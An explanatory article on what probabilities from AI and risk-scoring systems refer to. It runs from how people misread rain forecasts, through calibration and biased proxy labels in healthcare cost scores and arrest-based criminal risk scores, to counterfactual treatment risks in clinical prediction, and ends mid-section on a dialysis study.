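# What an AI system's confidence number refers to

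## What does a probability need before it means something definite?

Many AI systems attach a number to what they predict. Hospital software gives a patient's risk of a heart attack as a percentage. Some courts in the United States consult scores for the risk that a defendant will offend again. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can output a percentage for how likely its answer is to be right, and AI forecasting systems put probabilities on elections and wars. People check these numbers against records of what happened, but they first have to settle what event the number refers to and which cases to count. Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for checking probabilities, traces those methods back to meteorology. A rain forecast is still the easiest example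 for seeing what can go wrong.

### A 30% chance of rain

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. Each person imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and picked the best of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain follows in about three cases out of ten.

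About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean, while about a quarter chose time and a few chose region. New York was the only city where a majority chose days. In the four European cities, between a fifth and a third did so, and time was the most common choice. The Europeans also picked days most often as the worst of the three readings, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd". Some people, answering in their own words, thought the forecast meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Familiarity with rain probabilities explained little of this. Dutch media had carried them since 1975, and the share choosing days did not rise with the number of years a country had used them.

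Someone who reads the 30% as a share of the time or of the region thinks rain is certain and is unsure only where it will fall or for how long. This error made little practical difference to these respondents. When asked at what probability they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, people who read the figure as a share of days answered 55.9% on average, compared with 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region.

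Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found that people had far more trouble identifying the event a forecast referred to than understanding the percentage. They questioned 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. On the percentage, 90% picked the right meaning of an 80% forecast (an easy question, since the right option mostly restated it), and 65% correctly turned a 20% forecast into odds of 8 to 2 against rain. The official definition of the event, in the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, is at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at any given point during a stated period of 1 to 12 hours. Only 39% of the Eugene group knew that the forecast concerned a single point, while 56% took it to mean rain somewhere in the area.

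Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to a missing reference class, the set of cases over which a probability is a frequency. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. Neither he nor his patients noticed the difference until he changed his wording and the patients became calmer.

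How many people misread a rain forecast depends a good deal on how the question is worded. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2018) replaced "days like tomorrow" with a share of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning computer simulations of the next day's weather. Among people who chose one of the readings on offer, 67% chose correctly, against 53% in an earlier sample with the old wording. *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?* (Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues, 2015) kept the old wording in and around Reading, England. Only 27% picked the answer about days, though many others answered "other" and repeated the forecast. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) used "the days for which this forecast is issued" in a representative survey of 1,004 people in Germany, and most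 still chose a wrong reading. The polling company YouGov got 63% correct answers from Americans about an 80% forecast, but its correct option was an 80% probability of rain "in your area", which leaves open whether a shower across town would count. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but it is much better established that people attach different events to the same number. Clearer wordings have so far brought only slight improvement.

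### Calibration and the choice of Y

The event whose frequency a probability has to match, with everything that pins the event down, is the probability's target. Write S for the stated probability, and write Y for the outcome on the target: 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive. A single case can hardly ever show whether this holds. For example, one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that only a large and varied set of forecasts can show how well calibrated a forecaster is. They reprint 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of these gave a probability between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%. With only fifteen cases, chance alone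 could easily produce this apparent small underestimate.

The ten forecasts below are invented. They all concern one city, and the last two columns hold two different records of the same days.

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Rain at the official gauge | Rain somewhere in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | no | no |
| 2 | 20% | no | no |
| 3 | 20% | yes | yes |
| 4 | 20% | no | no |
| 5 | 20% | no | yes |
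| 6 | 60% | yes | yes |
| 7 | 60% | no | yes |
| 8 | 60% | yes | yes |
| 9 | 60% | yes | yes |
| 10 | 60% | no | no |

At the gauge, rain fell on one of the five days with a 20% forecast and on three of the five with a 60% forecast, so the forecasts matched the frequencies exactly. Rain fell somewhere in the city on two of the 20% days and four of the 60% days, so those frequencies were 40% and 80%, and every forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasts are the same in both columns. Only Y changed, and the formula doesn't restrict what Y can be. Calling a set of probabilities "well calibrated" therefore has no definite meaning until Y is specified.

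The same holds for looser definitions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) requires only that the predictions for a given set of events add up to the number of those events that occur. The ten forecasts in the table add up to 4, so they meet this requirement for rain at the gauge, which fell on four days, but not for rain somewhere in the city, which fell on six.

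Work on AI predictions often uses two other measures, the Brier score and the AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. For the table, it is 0.20 with the gauge as Y and 0.24 with the whole city as Y. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level. It is 0.71 for both columns. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be the same for two events even when the probabilities are right for one and 20 percentage points off for the other.

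In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that all these measures take the same two inputs for each case, a confidence score and a label, which is the recorded answer for that case. The measures can be computed with any label. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so for those models readers have no published figures whose Y they could check.

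Some AI developers choose Y deliberately. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training language models to give their confidence, uses different targets before and after the model works on a question. Beforehand, the target is the share of the model's sampled attempts at that question that succeed. Afterwards, it is whether the particular answer is correct. If six attempts in ten succeed, the earlier target is 0.6 for all ten attempts, while the later one is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the four wrong ones. A user who sees "60%" beside an answer would need to know whether the figure describes the question or the answer.

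### What fixes a target

Anyone who wants to name Y has to settle five things.

- The event. "Rain" in an American forecast means at least 0.01 inch, so a drizzle that dampens the pavement and leaves less than that in the gauge counts as a dry day.
- The population. A school's exam pass rate of 90% may cover every pupil in the year, or only the pupils whom the school entered for the exam. The population supplies the reference class.
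- The time limit. A 5% chance that a washing machine will break down is good news over ten years and bad news over a week.
- The conditions. The chance that a houseplant dies during its owner's holiday depends on whether a neighbour comes in to water it.
- The judge. An 80% chance of passing a driving test is a chance that an examiner will pass the candidate, and another examiner might have failed the same drive.

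People often settle some of these points without noticing. The chance of rain in a phone app may refer to a particular hour or to a whole day, as the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* explains, and a day with a modest chance of rain in every hour can have a high chance overall. People can also judge a forecast by a broader event than the one in the official definition. In the survey behind *That's not what my app says*, a study of weather apps, for example, a large majority did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate when their own location stayed dry, as long as it had rained nearby.

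Conditions matter most in medicine, where doctors act on the prediction. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes the ordinary calibration check, which takes the patients with a predicted risk of 17% and tests whether about 17% of them have the event during follow-up. A prediction about what would happen under a particular treatment must instead be compared with how often the event would occur if all of those patients received that treatment, including those who actually received something else. An analyst can estimate that frequency from the records only by making additional assumptions.

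Even when all five points are settled, calibration is a property of a group of cases, and it doesn't show how well the number fits any one person in the group.

### Miscalibration and mismatch

A probability can be inaccurate for the event it refers to, or accurate but read as referring to a different event. An experiment at the National Weather Service office in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73 produced an example of each. For *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) collected 771 sets of forecasts from fourteen forecasters there. Each set included the average chance of rain at a point in the metropolitan area and the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges spread across it. Rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area, so the area probability cannot coherently be lower than the point probability and will normally be higher. But on 75.2% of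 occasions, the forecasters gave the same number for all eight forecasts in a set, which covered single gauges, the average point and the area.

The average point forecast was within 0.002 of the observed frequency of rain at the gauges, which was 0.227. The area forecasts averaged only 0.240, although rain fell on at least one gauge in 0.332 of the periods. The area forecasts had a definite target, which the researchers had printed on the response sheets, so the gap of about nine percentage points was miscalibration. The forecasts were also too low when Winkler and Murphy checked each stated probability separately.

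The point forecasts were about right on average. But a resident who took one as the chance of rain somewhere in St. Louis would have underestimated that chance by about ten percentage points on average, because the forecast referred to a different event. Professional forecasters also differed over which event a forecast should refer to. Among almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters who answered a questionnaire, 40.1% preferred the official point definition and 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Their answers indicated that they sometimes used unofficial definitions when preparing real forecasts.

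The standard remedy for miscalibration is what Silva Filho and colleagues call a calibration map, a correction that moves each score towards how often the event actually occurred at that score. Developers fit it using cases that they kept out of training and whose outcomes they know. It doesn't fix a mismatch, because it relies on the same labels as the test. If those labels are gauge readings, more data and a better correction only bring the forecasts closer to the frequency of rain at the gauge.

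In the rain example, anyone can measure the gap using a second set of gauges, but often no second record exists. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) considers COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Earlier statistical tests, which used rearrest as Y, had found the score well calibrated across racial groups. But a judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, and some people reoffend without being arrested. The score could therefore pass every test on arrest records and still be wrong about reoffending, by an amount that can't be measured from those records alone. From here on, the subject is mismatched targets like this one.

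## What if the recorded outcome is not the one people care about?

If a judge reads a rearrest score as the chance of another crime, the size of the error depends on how many people with that score reoffend without being arrested and how many are arrested without reoffending. A short derivation gives the exact amount.

Keep Y for the recorded outcome, and write Y* for the intended outcome, the one that the reader of the score cares about. A recorded outcome that stands in for the intended one, as arrest does for offending, is a proxy outcome. Suppose that a score s is perfectly calibrated on Y. Then among all the people with that score, a share s have Y = 1 and the other 1 − s have Y = 0. Some people in each group may have Y* = 1, so

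P(Y* = 1 | s) = s · P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, s) + (1 − s) · P(Y* = 1 | Y = 0, s).

Subtracting s from both sides gives the error:

P(Y* = 1 | s) − s = P(Y = 0, Y* = 1 | s) − P(Y = 1, Y* = 0 | s).

The error is the share of people who had the intended outcome but weren't recorded as having it, minus the share who were recorded as having it but didn't. Its size can't exceed P(Y ≠ Y* | s), the share of people with that score whose record is wrong, and equals it when all the mistakes are of one kind. If the two kinds are equally common, they cancel, and the score is right about the intended outcome on average even though many individual records are wrong.

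Suppose the police in two towns arrest only people who have committed an offence. In each town, a calibrated score puts the risk of arrest at 30% for each of 100 people.

| Of 100 people with a score of 30% | Town A: police arrest 60% of offenders | Town B: police arrest 40% of offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Offend and are arrested | 30 | 30 |
| Offend and are not arrested | 20 | 45 |
| Do not offend | 50 | 25 |
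| Risk of offending | 50% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, the risk of offending is the risk of arrest divided by the share of offenders whom police arrest, which gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 in Town A and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 in Town B. As an estimate of offending, the score is too low by 20 percentage points in Town A and 45 in Town B. Anyone who checks only the arrest records will see thirty arrests per hundred people in both towns and conclude that the score works equally well in each.

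The score can also rank people wrongly. Someone in Town A with a score of 36% for risk of arrest has a 60% risk of offending, while someone in Town B with a score of 30% has a 75% risk of offending. If police arrested the same share of offenders everywhere, the ranking would be right, and dividing each score by that share would give the person's risk of offending. Differences in how often the record is wrong for different people therefore do more damage than the overall error rate.

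### Health costs in place of illness

Researchers can measure the gap between the recorded outcome and the one people care about when they have records of both. The best-known case comes from American hospitals. Many health systems use commercial software to help choose which chronically ill patients to enrol in care-management programmes, which provide specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score of this kind, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in a large health system.

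The score predicted each patient's future healthcare costs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could enter with input from their doctor. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the study's authors worked, reports that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Cost is an amount of money, so calibration here means that average costs match at each score. By that test, the score was well calibrated for both groups.

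The score was much worse at predicting illness. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary of the study, reports that Black patients at the cut-off for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. This is because American health systems spend less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient. Poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments, and some Black patients have less trust in their doctors, so they receive less treatment and cost less. A Black patient with $5,000 of costs is therefore sicker, on average, than a White patient with the same bill.

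Counting the enrolled patients would not have exposed the problem, because the programme seemed to favour Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues calculated what the Black share would be if illness decided who qualified. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off, one at a time, with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share rose to 46.5%. That figure comes from this calculation, not from a retrained model. It also takes the number of chronic illnesses as the measure of who should get help, whereas a hospital might prefer to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most.

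In a more recent audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used public synthetic data that imitate the original patient records. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patients who were alike in the features that predict illness. They detected no error across all patients together, but the predictions were too low in a group of very sick patients, which held a third of the patient-years, and too high elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that group, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Converting the score did not solve the problem, because two patients with the same cost score still get the same illness prediction, however different their health.

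### Arrests in place of offences

Nobody has a list of every crime and who committed it, so researchers can't repeat the hospital study for criminal risk scores, but they can check how often known offences lead to an arrest. Many researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as the fairest available proxy for offending, partly because police have less discretion over arrests for violence than for minor crimes. Surveys of victims also suggest that violent offenders and the people arrested for violence have roughly the same racial make-up.

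*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police recorded each person as Black or White.

| Crime | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
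|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Taken at face value, these rates suggest that arrest data understate violent offending more for Black people than for White people, especially for robbery and assault. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Most of Tennessee's Black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were less common, which produced a 20-point gap statewide.

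When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, but only 3 to 4% higher in assaults. They found no significant difference for rape and murder. The direction of the difference also depended on which incidents they included. Among rapes and simple assaults with Black victims, for example, White offenders appeared less likely to be arrested than Black offenders. They concluded that no single figure for the effect of race would be reliable. To explain the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders, they suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, and that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute.

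Earlier research suggests the opposite for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders and racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A score for rearrest on any charge therefore combines offences with opposite errors, and the net effect for a particular defendant is hard to guess. The type of crime also matters regardless of race. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a rearrest score may understate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault, because few reported rapes lead to an arrest.

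Dividing by the arrest rate, as with Towns A and B, would not work for Nashville and Memphis. Their rates are per incident, while a risk score concerns one person over months or years, and someone who offends repeatedly could be arrested for any of the offences. If each offence led to arrest independently with the Memphis probability of 26%, someone who committed three would have a 59% chance of at least one arrest. With the Nashville probability of 54%, the chance would be 90%. The correction therefore requires knowing how often each person offends, which the FBI's data do not record. The data also omit unreported crimes. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police, so the arrest rates in the table are probably too high as shares of all violent crime. Nor do the data identify wrongful arrests, which are errors in the opposite direction.

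Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found an extensive literature on arrests, but little research that tried to measure how much bias arrests introduce into the risk scores judges see. Most tests of the scores for racial bias have in effect assumed that arrests are an unbiased measure of offending, despite good evidence that the measure is flawed.

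### When more information makes a score worse

Developers usually give a model all the data they have, expecting it to ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can backfire when the label is a biased proxy. Let X be the information that a model already uses and Z an extra piece of information. Write g for the best prediction of the proxy Y from X alone, and f for the best prediction of Y from X and Z together. In the notation used here, their theorem states that adding Z changes the average squared error on the intended outcome by

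E[(f − Y*)²] − E[(g − Y*)²] = E[Var(f | X)] − 2 · E[Cov(f, Y* | X)].

The variance measures how much Z moves the predictions among people who are alike on X. The covariance measures whether the people whose predictions Z raises also tend to have higher values of Y*. If Y* is simply Y, the covariance equals the variance, so the right-hand side is negative or zero and the extra information can only help. This is the usual argument for using all the data. If Y is a biased proxy for Y*, the extra information helps only when the covariance is more than half the variance. If the covariance is zero or negative, Z makes the predictions of Y* worse whenever it changes them.

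Policing shows how the covariance can be negative. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose also that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes. Because it takes fewer offences to accumulate the same number of arrests in the heavily policed neighbourhood, the person there has probably committed fewer offences and is therefore less likely to offend again. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because more police are watching. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will raise this person's score when it should lower it.

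Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then looked at 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained two models to predict rearrest, one using age and past arrests, and the other also using whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because no record of true offending exists, they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime among people of the same age and arrest record. The model without neighbourhood had the higher AUROC for offending when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend, and the model with it had the higher AUROC when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right, so developers have to decide on other grounds whether to include neighbourhood.

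For healthcare, the researchers could check the predictions against a second outcome in a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained one model to predict future costs from 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race, and another from only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Both models were trained on the same biased label, so the improvement came entirely from leaving predictors out.

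*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a related result for models that score written applications. Suppose the labels favour men by a fixed amount, and a model predicts these labels perfectly from some representation of the text. The model's predictions then favour men to a degree that depends on how well the representation reveals an applicant's gender. If it reveals nothing about gender, the biased labels add nothing to the gap in predicted scores between otherwise identical applications from men and women. Developers can therefore reduce the effect of biased labels through their choice of inputs, though they need some idea of which group the labels favour.

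### Five ways in which outcome records mislead

Records can differ from what a decision-maker wants to know for reasons other than a wrong choice of outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists five sources of "target variable bias", a systematic difference between the outcome experts care about and the one in the data.

- Outcome measurement error. The recorded outcome measures the intended one badly, as when arrest stands for offending or a manager's review stands for job performance. Labels that human raters assign can have this problem too.
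- Intervention effects. An earlier decision changed the outcome, as when a patient stayed well because of a treatment.
- Selective labels. The outcome exists only for some cases. Courts can see whether a defendant is rearrested before trial only if a judge released that defendant.
- Selection bias. Past decisions depended on the features of each case, so some kinds of people are scarce in the outcome data. If judges rarely released a certain group, a model has few examples from which to learn about it.
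- Confounding. Something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome. A social worker may have heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the database, and a model will then misjudge what the decision itself achieved.

Measurement error can arise in any prediction task, even one as simple as estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph. The other four problems arise only when the decision that the score informs can also affect the outcome, as it does with bail, medical treatment and child protection. Several of the five problems can occur together. A bail score may be based on arrests, which are a poor measure of offending, and only on the arrests of people whom judges released.

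Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test for finding such problems before developers build anything. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues devised it while studying child-welfare software. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For example, a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would still miss every offender the police never catch, and one that predicted medical costs perfectly would still rank a patient who can't get to a doctor as healthy.

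### The case for using a proxy anyway

Developers rely on proxies partly because they can't train or test a model on an outcome that nobody records. Costs appear in many datasets and need little cleaning. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the 2019 study, called cost "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has" in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Sicker patients tend to cost more, and his team considered cost a reasonable choice in some respects. The alternative to an imperfect score is often a hurried human decision, and a long line of research has found that statistical predictions beat expert judgment in many tasks.

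The hospital study weakens the argument from correlation. Cost and illness were strongly correlated across all patients, yet Black and White patients with very different needs still received the same score. A correlation can be high even when errors for a minority are large, because a group that makes up 12% of the patients has limited influence on the overall figure. A proxy's error needs to be unrelated to the predictors and to the groups that matter, and neither costs nor arrests meet that condition. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that proxies that do meet it are fairly harmless, because adding information still generally improves the predictions when the recorded outcome equals the intended one plus independent noise.

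The comparison with human judgment is harder to settle, because it usually depends on the same proxy. Guerdan and colleagues point out that studies of people and AI working together typically score both against whatever label the existing data contain. If a model predicts rearrest better than judges do, it may also predict offending better, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be correct predictions about defendants who offended but were never arrested. The argument is therefore strongest where someone has tested both the model and the people against a second outcome, or where there are good reasons to think the proxy's errors are small.

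Routine quality checks don't show whether a system predicts the outcome people care about. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for healthcare organisations, explains why by contrasting the cost score with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters measure the right quantity, but less accurately in Black patients, so an ordinary accuracy check by race can reveal the fault. The cost score would have passed the same check even though it predicted the wrong quantity. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found that algorithms predicted the wrong outcome far more often than they predicted the right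 one inaccurately. Those organisations had asked them for help, so the finding may not hold for algorithms in general.

### Changing the label

The most direct remedy is to train the model on an outcome closer to the intended one. After the 2019 study, the maker of the cost score confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It also worked with the researchers on a new version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. For each version, they measured how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The new version reduced that excess by 84% according to NIHCM, and by 86% according to Chicago Booth.

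*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 reanalysis, tested whether a small sample would be enough to pick the better label. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels for 1,024 patients, half of them Black. Among high-risk patients, its measure of bias differed by race under both cost labels, and it detected no difference under chronic conditions. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, but the result agrees with the larger study.

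The better label is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the medical record only after it is diagnosed, and people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed illness. If Black patients in the hospital data had more undiagnosed conditions, the gap in true illness was larger than 26%, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep some of the old bias. Using several outcomes offers some protection. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training on one proxy and testing the model on others that experts consider relevant. For child welfare, these might include later referrals, placement in foster care and hospital visits. The test is weaker when the outcomes share a fault, as arrests and convictions do, because both depend on police decisions.

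Outsiders who want to run such a test need both the score and a second outcome, and often they have neither. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, could not obtain the lender's own risk score, so it rebuilt one from the same data and compared it with actual defaults. The rebuilt score led to loans that were relatively cheap for Black borrowers and relatively expensive for women, given how often each group defaulted. Because default is the event a credit score is supposed to predict, the audit found miscalibration and did not test for a mismatch. A second audit by Modenesi and colleagues also found miscalibration without testing for a mismatch. It examined APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to benchmark their death rates. In a low-risk group that held half of the stays examined, predicted hospital mortality was more than twice the observed rate.

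When no better label exists, statisticians can model the proxy's errors. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, did this for diabetes, where surveys record whether a person has been diagnosed, not whether they have the disease. They assumed that nobody receives a false diagnosis, and that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. They took the rough size of this difference from public-health research on undiagnosed diabetes. In the formula at the start of this section, they set P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, s) to 1 and used that research to estimate P(Y* = 1 | Y = 0, s), which differs between insured and uninsured people. Their predictions were more accurate and fairer to the uninsured than those of a model trained directly on diagnoses.

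Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated policing example, where it predicted better than leaving out the neighbourhood did. The improvement depends on outside knowledge being roughly correct. When that knowledge is limited, they recommend running the model under a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. For the 100 people in the invented example, if the plausible range for the share of offenders arrested is 40 to 60%, a 30% risk of arrest would mean a risk of offending between 50 and 75%.

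## Does a risk score assume that the person will be treated?

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send those at low risk home with antibiotics. About 10% of the patients died. The team's neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, but it was hard to see what it had learned. Another model, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

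The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, yet they thought the rule was probably true of the data. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, reports their explanation that hospitals had probably admitted most asthmatic patients immediately, some of them to intensive care, and that people with asthma also tend to watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Their low death rate came from fast and intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home because of a low score would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. According to Caruana (2017), the team judged the neural network unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method.

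Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care. The records counted the deaths correctly, but they showed who died after the care patients actually received. Tal calls it target specification bias when the outcome that decision-makers have in mind differs from the one the labels stand for, even if every label is accurate. The pneumonia model had the right event, population, time limit and judge, but the wrong conditions.

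A bad proxy is a different problem. Healthcare costs and illness are different things, and the maker of the cost score could improve it by training on chronic conditions as well. In the pneumonia case, the recorded outcome and the intended one were both death. No better label was available, because doctors would have had to withhold special treatment from asthmatics to record deaths under equal care. Tal compares this with atomic clocks. The official second is defined by a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory can provide, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal and correct for it. A risk under conditions that never held must also be inferred, using assumptions that the records alone can't supply.

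The formula for the error of a proxy still applies here. Let Y be the recorded event and Y* the event as it would have been without treatment. If the treatment never causes the event, the two can differ in only one way, when a patient would have had the event but treatment prevented it. For a score s that is calibrated on the records,

untreated risk − s = P(treatment prevented the event | s).

Untreated risk is the chance of the event if the patient never received the treatment. The gap between untreated risk and the risk score is small when treatment is rare or weak, and can be large when treatment is common and effective. It can't exceed the share of patients with that score who received the treatment. But nobody can count prevented events the way Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses.

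### Four risks for the same patient

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four risks that a clinical model might predict when some patients start treatment later. They call each one a predictimand, meaning the exact risk a model aims at, including how it handles later treatment. They adapted the idea from a European guideline on drug trials.

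Suppose a patient is not yet receiving the treatment. Let T be the time until the event, V the time until treatment starts, h the length of time the prediction covers, and X what the doctor knows about the patient at the start.

- Ignore treatment: P(T ≤ h | X). This is the chance of the event within the period, whether or not treatment starts first.
- Composite: P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X). This is the chance that the patient either has the event or starts treatment within the period.
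- While untreated: P(T ≤ h, T < V | X). This is the chance that the event happens within the period and before any treatment.
- Hypothetical: P(T^(v=∞) ≤ h | X). Here T^(v=∞) is the time at which the event would happen if treatment never started, so this is the untreated risk.

The "ignore treatment" risk suits a patient who wants to know what usually happens under normal care. Researchers have to keep following patients after treatment begins to estimate this risk. The estimate stays accurate at a new clinic only if that clinic treats each kind of patient about as often as the clinics in the original data did. If an effective treatment is scarcer there, more patients will have the event than the score predicts.

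The composite risk counts treatment as a bad outcome, which can make sense when treatment is a sign of serious illness. Heart researchers sometimes count an operation to open or bypass a blocked artery together with heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, because the operation may have prevented a heart attack. One minus the composite risk is the chance of staying free of the event without needing treatment. The predictions will be too low at a clinic that operates more readily, even if its patients are no sicker.

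The "while untreated" risk is useful when patients have to wait for treatment, such as a liver transplant. At a clinic where livers arrive sooner, fewer patients will die waiting than the score predicts. Researchers can easily estimate the wrong quantity. Many stop counting patients at transplant, as they would for patients who moved abroad. Standard methods then assume that these patients would have kept dying at the same rate as similar patients still on the list. The result includes deaths that transplants prevented, and for liver patients it has overstated how many actually die waiting.

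Someone deciding whether to start a treatment needs the hypothetical risk. A couple considering IVF, for example, would want to know their chance of a pregnancy without it. This risk doesn't depend on how often a clinic treats people, so a difference in treatment practice doesn't make it wrong. The other three risks reflect doctors' past treatment decisions. If doctors use one of them to decide whom to treat, their decisions change and the predictions stop being accurate. The hypothetical risk avoids that problem, but estimating it requires stronger assumptions about why some patients received treatment and others didn't.

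### Ten years on dialysis

van Geloven and colleagues calculated all four risks for patients with kidney failure, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment. Their data came from a Dutch study of adults who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. They followed 2,045 patients until February 2015, with a median follow-up of 5.1 years. In that time 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The original study stopped following patients at transplant, so the researchers found the later deaths in a national registry.

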